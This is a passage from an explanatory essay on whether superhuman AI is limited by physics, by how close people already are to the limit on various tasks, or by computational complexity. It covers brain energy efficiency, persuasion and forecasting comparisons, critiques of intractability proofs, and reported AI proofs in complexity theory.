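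Wolpert also expects the bound to be far too generous. A neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its axon, and he thinks the energy this takes is nowhere near the theoretical minimum. The physicist Jess Riedel agrees in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). His example is the signal to kick a leg, which carries very few bits but uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for them.

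### Is the brain close to the limit for its design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts the gap at about one order of magnitude for a machine of the brain's size.

Cannell argues that a switch that uses only the Landauer minimum is as likely to end up wrong as right. A reliable one needs about one electronvolt, some fifty times the minimum at body temperature. He then treats every wire or nerve fibre as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses a similar amount of energy for every bit that passes. On this model, the brain's fibres need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

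The synapses need about as much again. Cannell regards a synapse as an analogue multiplier that represents numbers as amounts of electric charge. To be accurate to 8 bits, it must move around 100,000 charged particles, because random noise would swamp the signal from fewer. That brings the minimum for the whole brain to between 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he takes as its actual consumption.

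Physicists have questioned Cannell's treatment of wires. His model predicts about 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) for each bit sent one millimetre along a wire at one volt, and he notes that real chips use about that much. But the energy needed to charge an ordinary wire is similar, and it depends on the wire's capacitance and the square of the voltage, not on the Landauer limit. The two explanations give different predictions at lower voltages. At a tenth of a volt, the charging energy falls a hundredfold, while Cannell's figure falls only tenfold.

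His account of reliability is open to a similar objection. A high energy barrier stops a bit from flipping by accident, but a machine need not turn all of that energy into heat whenever it changes the bit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, describes hardware designed to lose almost none of it. The debate page *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* argues that reversible machines would need energy to correct errors and would have to be much larger and slower. It therefore claims only that the brain comes close to the best trade-off available to a practical 10-watt computer.

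Put that way, Cannell may well be roughly right. The rough calculation above also left only a factor of 60 once it included communication. But this covers only a narrow class of machines, those that are warm and wired, erase bits and run on 10 watts. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a direct reply to Cannell, disputes even the claim about thermodynamics. The limits on machines in general are much further off. By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform about 10^40 operations a second. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 5,000 bit operations per FLOP, the brain performs about 5 × 10^18, which is 21 orders of magnitude lower. With Dettmers's figure for the brain, the gap is still 15 orders of magnitude.

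### Limits that come from being an animal

The body limited how the human brain could evolve. A baby's head must pass through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to run on the food a person can find. Brain tissue already uses about ten times as much power for its size as the rest of the body, according to Cannell. It also has to stay cool. If a brain were a tenth as wide but used the same power, and could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

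The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain. A signal travelling at half the speed of light crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in about seven microseconds, about 1/150 of the time. Byrnes thinks the entire cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for the delay in nerve signals.

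Relaxing these constraints would not by itself produce more intelligence. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, compared with about 20 billion in humans, but they aren't better than humans at mathematics. A larger machine's gains from its size depend on how it learns and what it learns.

### Why efficiency per watt does not cap intelligence

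Even if the brain is so efficient that it is hard to beat on 20 watts, AI can use much more power. An aeroplane can likewise cross the Atlantic much faster than a goose, even if it burns far more energy. A machine that matched one person but used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A participant in the debate over Cannell's essay argued along these lines that the dispute about energy matters little. A one-gigawatt data centre could run 50,000 such machines.

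Cannell infers that progress should slow once machines match the brain, because conventional hardware will then have few easy improvements left, but he too infers no cap on intelligence. He estimates that with the right software, about 1,000 graphics processors could run about 1,000 brain-sized agents, each using a kilowatt or less. He expects power needs to fall eventually to 10 watts per agent, and the world's electricity to support up to a trillion agents.

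Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Cannell calculates that one 2021 processor could match the brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory, so his agents share a thousand processors. He counts about 10^15 bits in the synapses, but Byrnes thinks what a person has learned would fit into 10^11 bits or fewer, about 12 gigabytes. This difference of four orders of magnitude determines whether a single human-level AI needs a room full of equipment or a gaming PC.

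Extra power can also increase speed. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and Cannell estimates that an artificial brain built on the same plan but running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts. It could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, and would need heat sinks and fans like those graphics processors already have. People recognise a complicated scene in perhaps a dozen to a hundred steps, and Cannell doubts that any program could manage with many fewer. If he is right, a machine would outpace us because each step was quicker. Experiments and conversations with people would still take as long as they do now.

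Software is also easy to copy. Educating a person takes about twenty years, and nobody can duplicate the result. Training a model also takes a lot of computing, but running it takes far less. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and uses 10^10 to classify one picture, so the computing used to train it could classify a billion pictures. A developer with enough hardware to train a human-level system could probably use that hardware to run many copies of it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for another decade, the compute that runs one AI instance today could grow enough to run more instances than there are people.

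Copies can also pool what they learn. When one self-driving car encounters a new situation, it can send a record of what happened to a central computer, which retrains the software for every car in the fleet. People have to pass on their experience through speech, writing and practice, and much of it is lost when they die. But a thousand copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so they are less useful than a thousand people who think differently. And copies whose parameters stay fixed in use can pool lasting skills only at the next round of training.

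## Asking which tasks leave room for better-than-human performance

A careful child can play tic-tac-toe as well as any machine ever will, because the best strategy is easy to learn and never loses. Hutter uses the game to show that intelligence can have an upper limit. A computer a million times faster would only reach the same draw sooner. The computing power that physics allows beyond the brain's therefore matters only on tasks where people still fall short of the best possible result.

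### Averaging over every task

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single score for the intelligence of any agent, human or machine:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment with its own rules and rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. The sum covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate.

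Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable world as a hypothesis and giving simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it adjusts the weights by the rules of probability and takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward across all the hypotheses. It explores when the information is likely to increase later reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to work through infinitely many programs, including some that never finish.

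If brains are computable, as Hutter assumes, every person and every machine scores below AIXI, and better programs can keep getting closer to it. But the theory doesn't show how far below AIXI people are, since nobody can calculate a person's score. Hutter doubts that people achieve their goals nearly as well as possible, though he admits he can't rule it out.

The score is also an average over tasks, most of which interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. To find out where AI could outperform people, we have to look at particular kinds of task.

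### Games with fixed rules

The perfect strategy in chess is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the best move. There are too many lines for any person or machine to do this, but machines now easily beat the best human players, so those players were well short of perfect.

Chess engines and people rarely meet in rated games, so their ratings are hard to compare. A better measure is how large a head start a human needs to win. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when a machine first beat the world champion in 1997, people could still win with a one-pawn head start. The machines' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. The essay puts a three-pawn head start at about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. In Go, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and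 a year later its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version a hundred games to none.

People had studied both games for centuries, with fame and money as rewards, so long practice by many talented people doesn't guarantee that they are near the limit. But games are unusually easy for a machine to improve at, because the rules are exact, the result is clear, and a program can practise against itself millions of times at almost no risk. Mathematics and coding share some of these advantages, because a computer can check many of the answers.

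The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think games give a misleading picture of superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people lose at chess mainly because they calculate slowly, and that speed is irrelevant to most real work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge. They expect AI to outperform people at few real-world tasks the way it does at chess.

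### Where chance may set the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from inherent randomness, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

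The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The software randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political control chat, without telling them whether their partner was human.

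The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control chat | AI's lead in points |
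|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI may have argued no better, word for word, than a good debater, so human slowness matters in at least one important task that doesn't look like a test of speed.

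This result counts heavily against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion by text, but it doesn't settle the prediction about self-interest, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly.

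The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments covered only typed conversations between strangers, so a trusted friend, or a salesperson talking face to face, might do better than the debaters did.

People have quickly lost their lead over AI in forecasting. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that people were still ahead, but projected that AI could pass its community of users by April and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds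 of entrants answered questions about events over about four months, including the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. They earned more points for forecasts that were closer to the outcome and stayed close for longer.

One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. Only a year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Google's Gemini had finished 37th of 551.

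The cup did not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because its questions went well beyond geopolitics and the people who entered were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that sports or climate records can settle some of the questions, whereas decision-makers ask about new and poorly documented situations.

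Another problem is that a system can look as good as the crowd by copying its forecast. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. *The Copier Line* compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

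AI has caught up with skilled people on many short-range forecasting questions but hasn't clearly surpassed them. This parity in 2026 doesn't tell us where the limit is. Two forecasters at the limit of what anyone can know would score about the same, but a fast-improving machine would also match people for a while as it passed them.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on box-office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that little predictable information is left. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches even, which makes sport one of the hardest things to predict. It gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

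Even then the practical gains may look modest. Suppose a market gives a 50% chance to something that then happens. The essay's guess, based on rough analogies with chess and earlier forecasting tools, is that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. This illustrates how an AI could be far better than people and still be uncertain. Weather forecasting has a firmer limit. Forecasts become little better than chance after about 15 days, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until they swamp the prediction.

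### Where the world sets the pace

Other tasks leave plenty of room for better answers, but finding out what works takes a long time. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and a new factory has to be built before anyone can see whether it works. Genewein and colleagues list the time that real-world processes take among the limits on superintelligence, because no computer can yet simulate organisms, economies or societies precisely enough to replace every experiment.

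A hypothetical drug project lasts ten years, with seven spent on trials and three on design and analysis. A machine that did the design and analysis instantly would cut the total to seven years, making the project about 1.4 times as fast. Using more computing power to speed up that work would save no more time, so any further gain would have to come from running fewer trials, choosing better ones or running them side by side. A machine that picked a good drug at the first attempt could save years that people would have spent testing bad ones.

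Better reasoning can learn more from each experiment, but only up to a point. Even AIXI, which makes the fewest prediction errors possible on average across computable worlds, has to learn from observation which world it is in. Hutter also points out that if an agent thinks faster while its surroundings stay the same, it has more time to reflect on each observation but receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking.

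The need for real-world practice can also slow the development of AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to play board games better than any person in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of improvement required driving on real roads, and developers could expand that driving only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences or useful knowledge exists only inside organisations. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that the speed of progress is so strictly limited.

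People have to wait for the same trials and factories, so these delays don't show that human-level AI is far off. They matter more for superhuman AI, which might come up with ideas much faster than it could test them.

### Separating error from noise in a forecast

Suppose someone asks whether a ceasefire will last three months, and the best forecast that anyone could make from today's information is 70%. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If p is the forecast and q is the best possible forecast, the average score is

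q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

On the right-hand side, (p − q)² is error that a better forecaster could remove, and q(1 − q) is noise that stays the same whoever makes the forecast.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Removable error | Noise | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2100 | 0.2500 |
| AI | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| Best possible | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

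The AI has removed 94% of the expert's removable error, but its score is only 15% better. Luck can easily hide a difference that small. You would need about 54 independent questions like this one for the average gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the expert had said 62% instead of 50%, you would need about 200.

Nobody knows q for real questions, so we can't tell from a score alone how much of it is error and how much is noise. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench in October 2025. If 0.07 of that was noise, their forecasts were typically about 10 percentage points from the best possible ones, or about 20 points if only 0.04 was noise.

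The noise also depends on what a forecaster can find out. For one Metaculus question, an AI agent read Amharic election results in documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Few human forecasters could have done that, so the same uncertainty might have looked like chance to most of them. If a machine scored 0.06 on enough of the questions where superforecasters scored 0.081, at least a quarter of the superforecasters' score would turn out to be removable error.

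## Testing arguments from computational complexity and undecidability

Computers have mathematical limits as well as physical ones. Many problems are intractable, and some cannot be solved by any general method. These limits would apply even to a computer that reached Lloyd's physical limits.

Some writers think computational complexity and undecidability will hold back superhuman AI, because even a very clever machine would meet problems it couldn't solve. Others make the stronger claim that learning to behave like a person is an intractable problem. If that is true, machine learning will never produce human-level AI.

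### Easy, hard and impossible problems

A navigation program can find the shortest road between two towns quickly, even on a large map. With a simple method, twice as many junctions mean about four times as much work. Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called P, for polynomial time, because the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. (Strictly, P contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road shorter than 100 kilometres exists.)

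The delivery-route problem, here with a return home at the end, is harder. If someone proposes a round trip, the driver can easily check that it is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check form the class NP. Finding the trip may take far longer than checking it. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists believe none exists. The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question of whether there is one, known as P versus NP, as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

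A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example, which grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 work on what machines can compute, is predicting whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text. If H predicts that it will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that it will run for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist. Programmers can still tell whether many particular programs will stop.

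### Why more hardware helps so little

If each added item doubles the computation a search needs, a thousand times as much computation lets the search handle only about ten more items, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table compares this with slower rates of growth. The second row covers a decade in which effective compute grows tenfold each year, and the last row covers the gap between a laptop from 2000 and Lloyd's ultimate laptop.

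| Increase in computation | Cost doubles with each item | Cost rises 10% with each item | Cost grows as the square of the number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 more items | 72 more items | 32 times as many items |
| 10^10 times | 33 more items | 242 more items | 100,000 times as many items |
| 10^40 times | 133 more items | 966 more items | 10^20 times as many items |

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses this kind of growth as one of six arguments against a "singularity", in which a machine keeps redesigning itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity," Walsh writes, and no improvement makes an undecidable problem decidable. He does not argue that superhuman AI is impossible, and in 2016 he expected it in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056.

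The argument's main weakness, which Walsh acknowledges, is that complexity theory is largely about worst cases, while AI mostly uses heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in practice without a guarantee. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence still could not solve some classes of problem well, even approximately.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer, because a machine that was far better than people at medicine, law and engineering would be superhuman even if it could not determine, for every program, whether it stops.

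He also makes a much weaker suggestion, that quantum computers or an undiscovered form of "hypercomputation" could avoid the limits of complexity. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, given enough time, so quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems. The best general quantum search method takes the square root of the usual number of steps, so with a thousandfold increase in computation it could handle about twenty more items instead of ten. Hypercomputers would compute things that no ordinary computer can, but nobody has shown that they are physically possible.

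### How people solve hard problems anyway

On 18 March 2003, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. According to Eurasia Review, his route measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his route was at most 69 units, or 0.008%, too long. In May 2004, they proved that it was the shortest possible. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer of the time.

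The fastest known method with a guaranteed running time on every map takes roughly 2^n steps for n places. For Sweden that would be about 10^7,519 steps, and by Lloyd's estimate the universe has performed no more than 10^120 operations. The researchers succeeded because the map of Sweden is not a worst case and their methods ruled out huge numbers of routes at once. Their success doesn't mean that every map of that size can be solved in practice.

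When a nearly perfect answer is good enough, superhuman AI also has little left to improve. A superintelligence planning that trip in June 2003 could have shortened it by at most 0.008%.

Walsh is right that good approximations are not always available. One example is a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches. Each condition names a setting for each of three different switches and is met if at least one of them has its named setting. Setting the switches at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee meeting noticeably more than seven-eighths on every list whose conditions can all be met together. But this result, too, concerns the worst lists, and a program may do much better on lists that come from real engineering.

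Computational complexity and undecidability limit people too, unless brains can do something that computers cannot. No dispatcher can find the shortest route through 25,000 places unaided, and nobody can run Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI. The difficulty of a problem therefore can't explain why a machine would do worse on it than a person, so an argument against human-level AI needs another premise.

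Even a small advantage can decide a contest with many rounds. A player who wins 55% of single games wins a match of 101 games about 84% of the time and a match of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time. The computation needed to look further ahead in chess grows exponentially, but machines still became far better than any human champion. Slow gains from extra hardware could also be decisive in business or war if many small contests add up. They would help less with curing a disease, because a treatment that is slightly better than a rival's may still not work.

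### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply complexity theory to building AI. They say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that AI systems built in the near future can be "at best decoys". The popular version of the claim, published in the trade magazine Computable, is that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI with machine learning.

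Their formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, restates it as follows. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a person shows in it. The pairs come from a distribution D, which fixes how often each one appears. From samples of D, a learner must find a program A, no longer than a given length K, such that

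Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that counts as human-like in situation s, and n is the size of s. The left-hand side is the chance that the program's behaviour is human-like. The fraction on the right is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat random choice.

This is a very low bar. If five of a hundred possible behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 5.1% of the time could pass. The margin over guessing may shrink as situations get larger, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learner may also fail to produce such a program on most attempts. A proof that no fast learner can meet even this standard would be a strong result.

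To prove that a problem is hard, mathematicians often use a reduction. They show that a fast solution to it would also give a fast solution to a problem they already know to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, for which they rely on a hardness result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. A source produces strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does meaningfully better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The reduction works like this:

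1. Suppose that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the learner several times and test each program it produces on fresh examples. A lead of one percentage point over a coin toss would show up in some tens of thousands of examples.
4. If a short perfect program exists, some run should produce a program that beats the coin toss. If none exists, every run will fail the test.
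5. The fast learner has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that, even with the help of random choices, the learner in step 1 cannot exist.

### What is wrong with the proof

Guerzhoy mainly objects that D changes meaning between step 1 and step 2. In step 1, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 the learner receives strings and labels from any source. A learner that works well on human behaviour may fail on such data, and that failure would not show whether a short perfect program exists.

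Human behaviour and natural images are far from arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and natural images have edges, surfaces and objects. A learner can exploit these regularities.

The proof does work if step 1 assumes a learner that succeeds on every distribution. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A report on an earlier talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language research, included a qualification that points to this limitation, namely that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

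Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Every step stays the same if that task replaces human-level AI. The proof would therefore imply that learning the task is intractable, but a neural network learned it in 2012.

Guerzhoy sees further obstacles to repairing the proof. A mathematical argument about human-like behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it, and van Rooij and colleagues describe it only informally. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other, but a method with the right preferences can do very well on a particular problem. For example, networks that apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture learn to recognise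 images easily. Guerzhoy doesn't count leaving out inductive bias as an error in the original theorem, which concerns learners of every kind.

Another possible way to repair the argument is to point out that people can carry out some algorithms that are very hard to learn from their outputs. Suppose a spy encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers and uses each number once. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the list, but neither could another person, so the failure would not count against human-level AI. In more ordinary cases, people write down their intermediate steps, which makes learning easier. If the training data includes code for an algorithm, a model may not have to infer the algorithm from examples.

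These objections seem decisive against the theorem as a proof about human-level AI, but they don't show that machine learning will succeed. Guerzhoy acknowledges that researchers may never find a learning method with suitable preferences, though nobody has proved that they can't.

Even a repaired theorem would not show when human-level AI will arrive, or support the claim in Computable that there is too little computing power. To show that human-level AI needs too much computing power, someone would have to estimate how much it needs for situations of the size that people handle.

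### Other claims of impossibility

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such claims into categories by what a machine supposedly cannot do. It applies the categories to models that generate text one piece at a time, but they matter more widely because some would rule out all computers and others only one design or training method.

| Claim about human-level language | Example | What it would rule out |
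|---|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems | All ordinary computers |
| Computers could produce it, but far too slowly | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires an intractable kind of reasoning | All ordinary computers |
| Models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning from such data |
| The model's design cannot represent it | Comparisons of language models to simple tables of word sequences | That design |
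| It is not a computational process | The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning | Any purely computational system |

Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose concluded from this that human thought goes beyond what an ordinary computer can do. For his argument to work, he would have to show that people escape the limits that apply to the computer. Fodor's argument has a similar weakness, because he doesn't claim that people always find exact solutions to the problem he calls intractable.

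Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are really about learning. Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world. A large enough network could in principle represent one, so the disagreement is over whether training on text would produce it. Experiments can provide evidence about that question, but not about Gödel's theorems.

He adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes produced human minds, nature has already created human-level intelligence at least once. Anyone who says that no physical process can tractably do this must either accept that P equals NP or believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is strong evidence against the claim that creating human-level cognition is inherently intractable. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because evolution did not learn by copying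 examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, so engineers might still lack the time and resources to repeat the process.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the brain's complexity makes AGI impossible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out their reasoning. They hold that engineers can match human intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, which needs a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that mathematics cannot predict such systems accurately enough.

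Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most a practical impossibility with today's mathematics, since they haven't ruled out methods that nobody has invented yet. He also questions whether emulation is necessary, because a machine could produce the same results as a person by a different route. Human ability also covers a range, and the machine only has to get within it. Landgrebe and Smith ask for mathematical proof that self-driving cars are reliable, but he points out that there is no such proof for human drivers either.

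### A supposed limit that AI may have overturned

Some limits in complexity theory are only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n switches meets every condition on a list of the kind Håstad studied. The switches have 2^n possible settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. If they are right, better methods could make c smaller, but the worst-case number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

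On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved this false. Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof a few hours later. Both companies said their models had found the proofs on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Both also released versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

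Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time in OpenAI's paper. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O hides a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0, but this happens extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, a problem with a million switches would still need about 2^967,000 steps. Known methods take only about 1.31^n steps, and on the same assumptions the new method would be faster only on problems with more than 10^160 switches. A smaller constant would greatly reduce that number.

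Fortnow had not checked the proof himself, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a well-known sceptic about the hypothesis, to organise an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three wrote that their involvement was not a certification. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof in late November. They said the main ideas were their own but had used ChatGPT extensively.

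The hypothesis is very probably false, although in early December Eurasia Review still described the companies' results as claims. Lean guards against errors in the steps of a proof, but people must still check that the formal statement means what its authors intended. A hidden mistake is less likely when a proof is short and specialists can read it.

Researchers used the hypothesis to show that other problems had no faster solutions, and Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it. Fortnow notes that if the refutation holds, those conclusions may still be true but would need new proofs.

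The refutation would not settle P versus NP, because the new method is still much slower than polynomial time. It also doesn't speed up the delivery-route problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the gain disappears. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the refutation doesn't directly break existing encryption either. In an interview for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said the result opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many areas, while Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone.

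The argument about superhuman AI has to allow for the possibility that a conjectured limit is false, even one that researchers have relied on for 27 years. Other new results point towards firmer limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions have no efficient method of calculation. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the claim that P differs from NP, but proving it does not prove that claim. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof that P differs from NP might not be far off. Such a proof would strengthen Walsh's argument about worst cases, but it would not repair the proof about learning human behaviour, because the learner in that proof would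 still be receiving arbitrary data.

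## Checking whether chips, power and data will run short

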